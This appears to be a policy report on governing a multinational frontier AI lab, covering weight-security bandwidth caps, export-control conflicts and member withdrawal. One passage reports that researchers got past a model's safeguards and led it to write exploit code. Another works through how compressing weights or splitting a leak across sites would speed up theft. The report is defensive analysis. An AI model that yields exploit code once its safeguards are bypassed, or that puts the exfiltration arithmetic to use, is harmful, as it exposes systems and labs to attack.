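A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while its answers are mostly short texts. A lab can therefore connect the machines that hold the weights to the outside through a device that physically cannot send data faster than a set rate.

If the weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the outgoing link carries at most one megabit a second, sending them would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. The lab would have months to notice a steady leak, even if the thief fully controlled the computers inside.

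A link of one megabit a second can carry about 20,000 words a second. If each user reads 50 words a second, it could serve 400 people at once, which would suit a research team. A public service with a million users at once would need 2,400 megabits a second, a rate at which the weights could be leaked in under two hours. A lab that depends on sales would therefore have to give up most of this protection or serve customers with a weaker model kept elsewhere.

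A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size could cut the 185 days to about 46, though the copy would be slightly worse. If five sites held the same model and each had its own link, an organised thief could divide the compressed file among them and finish in nine or ten days. The lab should therefore set the limit for all its sites combined.

The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, so RAND's SL5 measures include supervising everyone with access and inspecting devices. Networks built to have no outside connection also leak. One expert told RAND that classified networks of this kind accidentally communicated with the internet about 300 times a year.

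The experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to ordinary work. Both views are reasonable, because limits are valuable for a secretive lab that sends out little but text, but much less so for a lab that must send out more data because it sells to the public.

Output limits do almost nothing to protect the lab's methods. A one-page description of a new training technique, at about 3,000 bytes, would pass through the same link in a fortieth of a second. The limits also don't stop a member from training its own model to imitate the lab's answers, a technique called distillation. The link could carry nearly two billion words a day, which is plenty of training material. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out only final answers and keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside, which would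 leave an imitator with less to learn from.

The limits also affect where the lab can train. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each group of machines that holds weights in a single building and move larger amounts of data only on encrypted disks. They admit this may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites, and they are unsure whether any long-distance connection can resist a top intelligence agency.

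A rule that every training run must stay in one building would be a serious problem for Forethought's plan to split the computing power between the United States and the other founders. Each run would also have to stay in one country, and the largest would probably take place in the country with the largest data centre. The rule is meant to protect the weights from outsiders, but it would give that host country more complete control over them. Founders could alternate the largest runs between two countries, or allow training across borders and accept a greater risk of theft by outsiders. Alternation seems safer, provided that each country's data centre is big enough.

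### CERN's openness and the IAEA's confidentiality

CERN avoids most of these problems because its convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. In 1993 it put the software for the World Wide Web, which one of its scientists had invented, into the public domain. The scientists on its large experiments do keep new data to themselves at first so that they can analyse it before others, but in 2020 they agreed to begin releasing it about five years after collection.

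The IAEA has the opposite duty, to protect its members' secrets. Its inspectors visit factories and laboratories that belong to governments and companies, so its Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn in their work. Its standard inspection agreement lets a state keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises for inspectors to read there. The Additional Protocol of 1997 also lets a state hide commercial secrets during a visit, for example by covering equipment, as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check.

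Members' experts could read the lab's code and test its defences in a room on the site, then report their conclusions to the council without taking the details home. The IAEA's rules use this method to protect each state's secrets from other states, and it would also work for a joint lab that has to protect shared secrets from all its members. The council should assume that anything it receives in writing will leak, since the IAEA's confidential reports on Iran often reach journalists within hours of going to the agency's member states.

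Inspection can also be a cover for spying. In the 1990s UNSCOM, a United Nations commission, searched Iraq for banned weapons. American newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's inspection teams to plant equipment that intercepted Iraqi military communications. A joint lab should therefore inspect the inspectors' equipment and provide the computers they use.

A country can use a machine without learning its design, as France does with Urenco's centrifuges. In 2006 the French nuclear company Areva bought half of the business that makes them, and its enrichment plant in southern France uses them. The plant receives them as "black boxes", which the maker's staff install and maintain, and the French operators do not learn how they work. A member government could similarly use a joint lab's model through a service, without access to the weights.

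### Which secrets members could share

A joint lab could safely share many of its findings, as long as it separated what helps members use or check a model from what would help them build one.

| Information | Who could have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Most safety research and test methods | Everyone | Other labs can use it to make their models safer |
| Answers from approved models | Members, through a monitored service | Access is a large part of what members pay for |
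| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | The council and its inspectors | Members need them to vote, but details may help attackers |
| The lab's security plans | A small team of experts from several members | Nobody can check the defences without them, and a thief would want them most |
| Current training methods | Lab staff, divided by team | A few pages could save a rival months of work |
| Weights | Nobody in readable form | A single copy gives away the whole model |

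The hardest cases are safety findings that also make models stronger. A technique that makes a model follow complicated instructions reliably could make it safer, but would also make it more useful to an army. The lab could have a panel decide by a fixed date whether to keep each finding secret, so that secrecy did not become the default.

The lab could also release its training methods after a delay, as CERN's experiments do with data. If methods keep improving at their recent pace, a member that received them two years late would need about eight times as much computing as the lab to train an equally capable model, which might discourage it from competing. The delay would not make the methods harmless, because a model able to help someone attack a power grid in 2026 could still do so in 2028, when more countries could afford to build one. The lab should therefore delay longest, or indefinitely,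 for methods that produce abilities found to be dangerous in its safety tests.

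## When members' export-control laws conflict

A joint lab's council might agree to share a training method with every member, or to send a copy of the weights to a second data centre, and then find that one member's law forbids it. Export-control laws require a government licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. They mostly cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The American list includes advanced AI chips and the software and know-how for designing and making them. Governments have not settled whether to control model weights too.

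### How American law reaches a lab abroad

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues most American licences for dual-use items. Its rules still apply to a product after it leaves the United States, so a German company may need an American licence to pass an American chip on to a buyer in Malaysia. The rules also cover many products that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip from a Taiwanese factory is covered if the factory used certain American software or equipment to make it. Almost every advanced AI chip meets that test, so a lab that uses them has to deal with American law even if the United States is not a member.

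Sharing knowledge can count as an export even if nothing crosses a border. When someone in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreign national, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents of the United States. A matching rule applies abroad, so showing a controlled American chip design to a Chinese engineer in Munich would be a "deemed re-export" to China.

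Export controls exempt published information and most research that scientists intend to publish, so CERN's physicists can discuss most of their work without asking anyone's nationality. A frontier lab that kept its methods secret would not qualify for this exemption.

### The American rule on closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled model weights for the first time. It required a licence to send closed weights (those a developer keeps private) to any country if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, several times the computation used for GPT-4. According to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, published weights were exempt, as were closed models weaker than the best published ones.

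According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule also covered weights made outside the United States if the data centre that produced them used chips subject to American export controls, and further training did not change their status. A European lab's own model could therefore have come under those controls.

An exception let companies and institutes based in 18 allied countries receive weights without a licence. The 18 included the eight allies in Forethought's proposed founding group. But the list left out Poland and Luxembourg, two of EFAI's seven founders, so a lab with EFAI's membership would probably have needed American permission to give a Polish institute the weights of its largest model.

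BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally remove the control on weights until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

As of late 2026, no American export-control category specifically covers AI model weights. They are probably still "technology" under the general rules, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes, so giving a foreigner access to them can count as an export. Most such exports probably need no licence, but the Commerce Department can require a single company to get one by sending it a letter.

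### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for use in defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards, leading it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

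On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence for any export of either model, "including deemed export or deemed re-export", to any country or any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprinted a Bloomberg report. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

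Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that BIS had often sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one this broadly. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

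It was also doubtful that using a model online counts as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that a Fable 5 user never sees the weights or the code. The government's best reply is that customers can train a rival model on the answers, but the essay argues that this does not amount to releasing the technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

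On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of American organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised American officials earlier access to its future models. Anthropic maintained that the danger had been slight, because in its own test weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The government's review also seems to have been narrow. The head of BIS told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026).

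The allies got no advance warning or special treatment. The order covered their citizens too (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026), although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners' access with the government. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026).

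If a joint lab that sold €8 billion of services a year lost all its customers for those 18 days, it would lose about €400 million. Its members would face a more serious problem if their hospitals and ministries had built the model into their work. A country that uses a model through an American company's service can lose access in an evening, while one that runs its own copy of the weights can keep using the model but may still have trouble getting new chips.

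### The November 2026 rule on chips

When BIS removed the control on weights, it also wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will give companies based in China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries more than 12 million units of processing power, as measured on BIS's scale. That is roughly 300 of the Blackwell chips in Juijn and colleagues' budget, or less than a tenth of 1% of their lab's 400,000.

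A lab with a Chinese member would pass the limit almost immediately. If it set aside 60,000 chips for members' own use and Chinese companies got a tenth of them, they would have 6,000 chips, about 20 times the limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a data centre rents chips to a customer elsewhere that trains models for Chinese companies or supplies models to them. A European lab that rented chips from a data centre could therefore cause trouble for the data centre by offering its finished model to Chinese firms.

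National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can require a new authorisation for chips that are already installed if the data centre starts using them for a restricted customer. BIS has also told exporters to ask data centres whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. If a data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation.

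BIS may not have the authority for all of this. Before the rule, it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new law. The US House passed a version of the bill, but it has not become law. Even so, few suppliers would risk their licences to test the rule in court.

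### European and Chinese controls

The European Union's dual-use regulation requires a licence to send listed items out of the EU, including software and technical data sent by email. EU countries can move nearly everything on the list freely among themselves. Each country licenses exports by organisations based there, so a lab in Germany would apply to the German export office, BAFA. A 2025 update added some advanced computing chips to the list, but not model weights. A national authority can still demand a licence for an unlisted item if it suspects the buyer will use it for weapons of mass destruction, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. Countries can also add their own controls, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for chipmaking machines.

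EU law has no general equivalent of the deemed export. A German lab can normally teach its methods to a Chinese employee without a licence, although it may need one to give technical help to a temporary visitor if weapons are involved.

China's 2020 export-control law covers controlled items that Chinese citizens or organisations give to foreigners, even inside China. A separate list restricts exports of particular technologies. In August 2020 the government added personalised recommendation algorithms to that list, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of the video app TikTok. A company that wants to send "important data" abroad must also first pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China.

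China has also started to copy the American practice of controlling goods made abroad. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese licences for some products containing tiny amounts of its rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. It said it would review sales for military AI research case by case. China suspended the rule a month later in a truce with the United States.

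### When two laws demand opposite things

Suppose the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes to the lab's chip supplier and forbids further deliveries unless Chinese citizens stop working on the machines. If the director refuses to bar them, the deliveries stop. If the director complies, the lab may break a 2021 Chinese law against helping to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens. Anyone harmed can sue in a Chinese court, which could order the lab to pay from its property in China. In Germany, where employers may not discriminate by ethnic origin, a dismissed engineer could also argue that a ban based on nationality was ethnic discrimination.

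Expectations about disclosure can conflict too. BIS expects data centres to identify their customers, but Chinese law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign law-enforcement agency without official approval. A Chinese company that used the lab's chips might be unable to give the American supplier the answers it needed.

The legal immunity of a treaty organisation would solve only part of this problem. German courts could not hear the engineer's case, and the lab could ignore a letter from the US government, but Nvidia would still have to comply with any letter it received.

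EU law forbids European companies to obey certain listed American measures, all of which concern Cuba or Iran. The EU could add the American chip rules to that list. A European lab would then be in the same difficulty as a Chinese one, because it would have to choose between being fined in Europe and losing access to American chips.

### One model and two sites

A hypothetical lab in Germany uses Nvidia chips made in Taiwan and employs American, Chinese and German engineers. It trains a model and sends the weights to its second site, in Canada. The table shows where it would need permission under the rules of late 2026.

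| Step | Is a licence needed? | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chips go from Taiwan to Germany | Not an American one, unless the chips are for a Chinese company or Chinese companies will use more than the limit; perhaps a Taiwanese one | BIS; Taiwan's trade authority |
| Nvidia gives engineers confidential technical documents | Yes for the Chinese engineers, if the documents are on the American list; normally no for the others | BIS |
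| Chinese engineers bring methods or data from China | Yes, if the method is on China's list or the data counts as important | China's commerce ministry; the Cyberspace Administration |
| American engineers work on the model | Normally no, but yes if they support military intelligence in certain countries | BIS |
| The lab trains the model | Yes, if Chinese companies get more than the limit of computing power | BIS |
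| Weights go from Germany to Canada | Not while the EU's list leaves out weights, unless BAFA suspects a prohibited use | BAFA |
| Staff in Canada open the weights | Probably no, unless the model contains controlled American or Chinese technology | BIS; China's commerce ministry |

If no Chinese company uses the chips, this lab might need only a few licences. But BIS could add a licence requirement at almost any step that involves an American company or American technology, as it did with Fable 5. American rules normally give the government up to 90 days to decide on each application, which is as long as the example training run on 100,000 chips.

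The export controls on the weights would depend on where the second site was. Weights could go to Finland under EU law without a licence, while BAFA would examine a shipment to China much more closely. If the model used a restricted Chinese technique, Beijing might also claim a say in where the weights went.

Encryption could reduce the number of licences needed. Since 2016, American rules have not counted sending properly encrypted technical data as an export, as long as the sender does not deliberately store it in countries such as China or Russia, but giving someone the key does count. If the founders had split the key, they could send the encrypted weights to Canada and ask for permission only before unlocking them there. But each government could then forbid its own officials to contribute their part of the key, and under Forethought's two-thirds rule four refusals would block the second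 site.

### What the founders could do about it

| Remedy | Does it need legislation? | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty exemption | Yes, in most member countries and in the EU | A later law, or a member leaving |
| Standing general licence | Usually not | The agency that issued it |
| Separate compartments for staff | No | An order covering all foreigners |
| Only allied members | No | A change in who counts as an ally |

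The strongest protection would be a treaty exemption, in which members promise not to apply their export laws to transfers between the lab's sites or among its cleared staff. There is a precedent for goods in a 1946 convention, which lifts national prohibitions and restrictions on articles that the United Nations imports or exports for its official use. Founders would have to extend that exemption to software, knowledge and weights, which the convention's drafters did not have in mind.

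Exempting the lab from members' export controls would require legislatures to agree. In the United States, the president would need two thirds of the Senate to consent to a treaty, or both houses of Congress to pass a law, and a later Congress could override either. Germany could not by itself exempt the lab from the EU's regulation, so the EU would have to amend the regulation or join the treaty. Such agreements can take years even among close allies. Australia, Britain and the United States announced their AUKUS defence pact in September 2021, but Congress did not approve an exemption from American arms-export rules until December 2023, and it took effect in September 2024. Australia had to tighten its own law first, and some sensitive technologies still need licences.

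A standing general licence permits a whole class of transfers in advance, so nobody has to apply each time. The 2025 American exception for allied countries worked this way, and the EU has a general licence for most listed items going to countries such as Canada, Japan and the United States. Agencies can issue general licences quickly because they can do so under existing law, but they can withdraw them just as quickly. Founders could ask for a year's notice before a withdrawal, but an agency that invoked an emergency, as Lutnick did, would probably not wait.

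Compartments let the lab keep controlled documents and equipment away from staff whose nationality would require a licence. They work for narrow controls, such as those on chip designs, and the lab would need to divide its staff into teams for security anyway. They would not work against an order like the one on Fable 5. If 100 of a European lab's 1,000 staff were American, such an order would shut out the other 900, including the Germans.

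Admitting only allies would remove the conflicts with Chinese law and most of the November rule's restrictions, but it would not protect the lab from changes in US policy. Within 18 months, US administrations wrote a list of trusted countries that omitted Poland, abandoned the list, and then barred all foreigners from accessing two models.

The ITER fusion project has to manage controlled equipment among members that include the United States, Russia and China. Some fusion technology, such as equipment for handling the radioactive gas tritium, is on nuclear control lists. The founding agreement restricts what members share to peaceful uses and leaves each government to license the parts its own industry sends. This arrangement has survived serious disputes. For example, Russia shipped one of the reactor's ring magnets to France in November 2022, despite European sanctions over Ukraine. The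 same method would suit a joint lab's hardware, since members would contribute machines in much the same way. It would suit model weights less well, because a member that refused a licence would be holding back the lab's main product rather than one component.

CERN also buys controlled equipment, such as radiation-resistant electronics, under the suppliers' national export laws. It publishes its results openly, so a refused export licence can delay an experiment but cannot deny a member access to the results.

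For a lab run by mid-sized countries, general licences are the best starting point, because a treaty exemption might arrive years after the first training run. The lab should also keep its weights outside the United States and install its chips well before it needs them. If the United States then refused a licence, this would slow the lab's next model but not stop the current one from running.

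## When a member stops paying, leaves or turns hostile

A government that refuses an export licence still pays its share and votes in the council. Founders also need rules for a member that stops paying, leaves or turns hostile to the others. CERN, ITER and the IAEA handle these cases very differently.

### Debt, departure and closure

The entries below come from the CERN convention, the ITER Agreement in the Official Journal of the European Union and the IAEA Statute.

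| | CERN | ITER | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of vote for debt | When the debt exceeds the contributions due for this year and last year (V.8) | No rule | When the debt reaches the contributions due for the previous two years (XIX.A) |
| Punishment for breaking the rules | Expulsion, by two thirds of all members (XIII) | No rule | Suspension for persistent violations, by two thirds of members voting (XIX.B) |
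| Earliest withdrawal | Seven years after the convention took effect (XII) | After ten years, but never for Euratom, the host (26(1)) | After five years, or whenever a member rejects an amendment (XVIII.D) |
| When withdrawal takes effect | End of the financial year after the year of notice | The same (26(4)) | On written notice |
| What the leaver still owes | No rule | Its whole construction contribution, and a share of decommissioning if it leaves during operation (26(2)) | That year's budget contribution, and its project contracts (XVIII.E) |
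| How the organisation ends | Fewer than five members, or agreement (XIV) | After 35 years, with extensions of up to ten, or by agreement of all (24) | No rule |

A member that stopped paying CERN or the IAEA in January 2027 would keep its vote until early 2029. Under the same rule, a member that funds a quarter of a joint lab's €10 billion annual budget would owe €5 billion by then, and half the useful life of an AI chip would have passed. Founders could instead cut off a debtor's computing time and model access after 90 days and suspend its votes after six months. Losing access would matter more to a government that has lost interest in the lab, which may not miss its vote but would notice if its ministries could no longer use the model.

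ITER has no penalty for members that fall behind on their payments. When the US Congress withheld most of the American payment for 2008, the other six members could only complain.

Under the CERN and ITER rules, a departing member stays for one to two years after giving notice. That gives a physics laboratory time to replace the member's money and staff, but at a frontier lab the member could use that time to collect secrets. The member should lose access to the weights and current methods on the day it gives notice, and keep paying until its departure takes effect.

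The CERN convention also leaves open what a departing member owes for commitments CERN has already made, a question CERN's managers examined in a 2012 paper. The CERN Staff Association's *Social protection of CERN employees and pensioners* puts the liabilities at about CHF 7 billion for pensions and CHF 3 billion for health insurance, and the Association holds that members' contributions must cover both in full. If Germany had to settle its 20.4% share on leaving, it would owe about CHF 2 billion. A joint lab's long-term commitments would be mostly loans and electricity contracts, and its treaty should state each member's share of them.

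If the lab closes, its members must decide who gets the model. If CERN closed, its members would divide any surplus in proportion to what they had paid, but model weights can't be divided that way. If every member received a copy, a government that wanted one could push for closure. It would be safer to require the lab to destroy the weights, or to leave them encrypted with the key still split, unless the council unanimously decided otherwise.

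A fixed lifetime can also cut a project's work short. ITER's 35-year term ends in 2042, and the last five years are for shutting the reactor down. If the reactor starts in 2034, researchers would have about three years for experiments unless all seven members agree by 2036 to extend the term. Any member could refuse or demand something in return.

### The United States leaves ITER and comes back

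The United States left ITER before the project had a treaty. In 1992 it agreed with Europe, Japan and Russia to spend six years designing the reactor and to share the work equally. Congress cut the American fusion budget by about a third in 1996. When the design agreement ran out in 1998, Congress refused to pay for further work, and American participation ended the following year.

The project lost a quarter of its support and its design office in San Diego. The remaining three partners redesigned the reactor to cost about half as much, a change they had already begun to consider because the first design was too expensive for them as well. The departure may therefore have hurt them less than it seemed to at the time.

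The United States skipped roughly four years of ITER's costs and lost little by it. American researchers had no part in the redesign, but after President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the country would rejoin, it got the same 1/11 share as China, which joined the talks at about the same time. A frontier lab that allowed this would encourage members to sit out the expensive years and return once there was a good model. To prevent this, the lab could charge a returning member the contributions it had missed.

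### Britain's departure through Euratom

Britain took part in ITER through Euratom and was never a party to the ITER Agreement, which applies to the territories that the Euratom treaty covers (Article 21). When Britain left Euratom along with the European Union in 2020, it therefore dropped out of ITER without giving notice, and ITER's members had no vote on its departure.

Britain and the EU planned for Britain to rejoin Euratom's research programme as an associate, but a dispute over Northern Ireland delayed this. In September 2023 the British government decided to stay out and promised up to £650 million for a national fusion programme.

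After Britain left, Euratom still owed its full 5/11 of ITER's construction costs, so the other EU countries had to cover Britain's part. The EU set aside about €5.6 billion for ITER from 2021 to 2027. Britain used to provide about an eighth of the EU's budget, which suggests a gap of roughly €700 million. British companies, which had won contracts worth around half a billion euros, lost their normal way of getting new ones.

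When it left the EU, Britain also kept JET, Europe's shared fusion experiment near Oxford, although the EU paid for most of its operation. European scientists went on using it until it closed in December 2023, because both sides wanted them to. A joint AI lab's data centre could be in the same position, but its host would have much more reason to keep it for itself.

A lab that admitted the EU as a single member would face the problem Brexit raised whenever another country left the Union. EFAI's consortium would face it too, because EU states would found it and must hold most of its votes. The consortium's statutes could specify in advance whether a departing country may stay as an outside member and what happens to any computers on that country's territory.

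### Russia at CERN and at ITER

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN took 33 months to end its cooperation with Russian institutes. Russia was an observer there, not a member, and worked under a five-year agreement that renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice. The council suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks of the invasion and decided in December 2023 to let the agreement lapse (CERN, 2023). It expired on 30 November 2024.

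The break with Russia cost CERN 2.3 million Swiss francs a year towards running its experiments, plus 50 million francs' worth of equipment for upgrades, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). A spokesman told The Moscow Times that CERN expected no delay to the upgrade of its main accelerator. Its teams had used the long wait before the break to pass the Russians' tasks and know-how to other institutes. About 90 scientists found jobs with institutes elsewhere, so they could stay.

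Russia lost access to CERN's accelerator for about 500 people but regained some of their skills. The Russian Academy of Sciences prepared a programme to employ physicists returning from CERN, and the academy's president told RIA Novosti in February 2026 that many had already come home. He expects them to help with Russia's own large research machines.

At ITER, by contrast, the other six members have no power to remove Russia. When members of the European Parliament asked in 2025 how to end the project's dependence on Russia, the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, replied that a state can leave only by choice, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. In June 2026 ITER signed an agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute on joint research and training (ITER, 2026).

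Expelling Russia would also have been expensive. If construction costs $22 billion, as ITER's managers estimate, the other six members would have had to find about $2 billion. They would also have needed new suppliers for specialised parts such as gyrotrons, which heat the fuel with radio waves. By staying, Russia keeps its right to everything learned from the project.

The contrast has more to do with contracts than with principles. CERN could wait for its agreement with Russia to expire. If Russia had been a full member, two thirds of the council could have expelled it only for failing to meet its obligations under the convention, and a war elsewhere might not have counted as such a failure. Founders of a joint lab could copy the five-year agreement for secondary partners. For full members, they could make attacking another member or stealing the lab's secrets grounds for suspension. The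 accused member should not vote on its own suspension, because under Forethought's voting shares the other members could not otherwise suspend the United States.

Suspending a member is usually better than expelling it, because a suspended member still has duties and an expelled one may not. Even suspension can lead a government to leave. In June 1994 the IAEA's board halted most technical aid to North Korea, which had obstructed inspections, and North Korea withdrew from the agency within days. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

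### What a departing member takes with it

A country that left ITER would take home engineers and the right to use the project's inventions, but not a reactor. Its licences to those inventions survive withdrawal (Annex I, Article 9.2), which is fair, since the country has paid for them and must keep paying for construction.

A country that left a joint AI lab might have everything it needed to compete. If it had secretly copied the weights, it could run the model at once. Its returning researchers would know which training methods had worked and, just as usefully, which expensive experiments had failed. Any data centre on its territory would stay there. Forethought's plan puts half the data centres in the United States. In a lab the size of the one Juijn and colleagues costed, that half would be about €12 billion worth of chips and buildings.

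ITER's ban on withdrawal by the host would be worth copying, but it would only make a seizure illegal. To stop the host from using seized machines, the lab would have to rely on chips that need keys or renewed permission to run, and withhold both from machines in the host country.

Four remedies could reduce what a leaver gains, though inspectors would find some much easier to check than others.

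#### New keys

Suppose nine founding members each hold one share of the key to the stored weights, any six shares can unlock them, and one member leaves. The other eight could create a new key, encrypt the weights again and split the new key among themselves. The departed member's share would not unlock the new files, but it could still be combined with five other old shares to unlock any old copy, so the lab has to destroy those copies.

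Nobody can prove that a government has deleted its share of the old key. Inspectors can check only that the lab has wiped the old files, that its chips reject the old key, and that different groups of six new shares all open a test file. With eight founders left, a two-thirds majority still takes six, so any three could now block decryption, where it used to take four. New keys do not protect weights that the departed member has already copied in readable form.

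#### Buying out the leaver's shares

The remaining members could pay the leaver for its share of the lab's equipment and buildings. In the lab Juijn and colleagues describe, these would be half-worn and worth about €15 billion, so a member with a 10% stake would receive €1.5 billion, less its debts. An outside auditor could check the valuation by counting the chips and reading the accounts. The leaver might argue that the model was worth far more than the machines, so the founders should set the payment formula in the treaty.

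Paying a departing member in instalments would give the lab some leverage. It could pay about €190 million every three months for two years, and stop if the member broke its promises. This would restrain a mid-sized country more than a superpower. If the United States bought a departing ally's shares, it would gain votes. To prevent this, the lab could cancel the votes attached to those shares or offer the shares to the smaller members first.

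#### Fixed terms for staff

ITER appoints staff for up to five years at a time. Fixed terms at a frontier lab would limit how long each secondee could keep learning, but they would also send more people home. With 1,000 staff, about 200 would leave each year on five-year terms and 500 on two-year terms.

Paid leave between jobs would probably do more good. If 60 people worked directly with the weights, keeping them on full pay for a year after they left would cost about €30 million at the average salary Juijn and colleagues use, even if they all left at once. At the recent pace of improvement, a researcher who had been away for 16 months would know techniques that needed four times as much computation as the lab's newest ones for the same result.

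The lab could check tax and employment records to see where former staff worked if their governments cooperated, but a hostile government could employ them in secret. Staff should be free to stay when their country leaves, as some Russians did at CERN, although the lab would need to vet them again.

#### A temporary ban on rival training

Members could promise not to do large training runs of their own for, say, two years after leaving. This promise would have to remain binding after withdrawal, as existing obligations do under the ITER Agreement.

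Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of catching a training run that exceeded Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ operations. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a run of that size would occupy 100,000 chips for nearly four months and draw about 120 megawatts. Inspectors could look for it in chip sales, electricity records and satellite images, then visit the site and examine its logs. A government could hide the work better by dividing it among many small data centres or renting chips abroad. If it had stolen the weights, it could also improve them with runs far below the limit, so a ban on larger runs works best against a country that left with knowledge but not the weights.

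Forethought's draft treaty has no article on withdrawal, but one of its penalties might discourage members from leaving. The project would exclude countries that train frontier models without permission from AI-related trade. That could be a serious threat to New Zealand, but its force against the United States would depend on whether the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea were willing to stop supplying chipmaking machines and memory chips.

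### Agreements designed to expire

Founders can make departures less likely by promising to renegotiate. A government that dislikes the first rules then has a reason to stay and wait for better ones.

The United States wanted Intelsat's satellite system set up quickly and on favourable terms, and in return it agreed in the 1964 interim agreements to negotiate permanent ones. According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, the founders also settled in advance that the permanent agreements had to protect members' investments and give every party a part in deciding policy.

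The conference opened in February 1969 and made slow progress until Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. Delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The United States lost its majority and had to accept a procedure for approving regional satellite systems. It also lost Comsat's control of daily management, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

Forethought wants the same for AI, with a new treaty due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when AGI had arrived.

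The case for a temporary treaty is strong because nobody negotiating today can know what a much more capable AI would do to economies or armies, and a permanent treaty would write today's guesses into law. A temporary treaty also lets allies accept an American majority that they would refuse if it were permanent.

Intelsat's second negotiation went well for the smaller members partly because the United States still needed them. Satellites are of little use without ground stations, which stood on other countries' land. An American government with half the project's machines and an AI able to do most work might need its allies much less, and could offer them worse terms than before.

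The draft also doesn't specify what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the interim rules continued, the United States would keep its 52% and have no reason to compromise. If the treaty lapsed, the allies would lose their votes, and the United States would still have the data centres on its soil. Intelsat's talks took four years from the opening of the conference to the new rules, so talks at that pace would have to begin within a year of AGI to meet the deadline.

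Founders could choose a default that hurts the strongest member most. For example, the American share of the votes could fall automatically to 40% at the deadline unless the members had agreed otherwise. Setting the deadline at a fixed early date, rather than at the arrival of AGI, would also help, because a government that benefits from delay could dispute for years whether AGI exists. Neither rule could force a superpower to give up what it held, but both would oblige it to break the treaty openly instead of letting the talks drag on.
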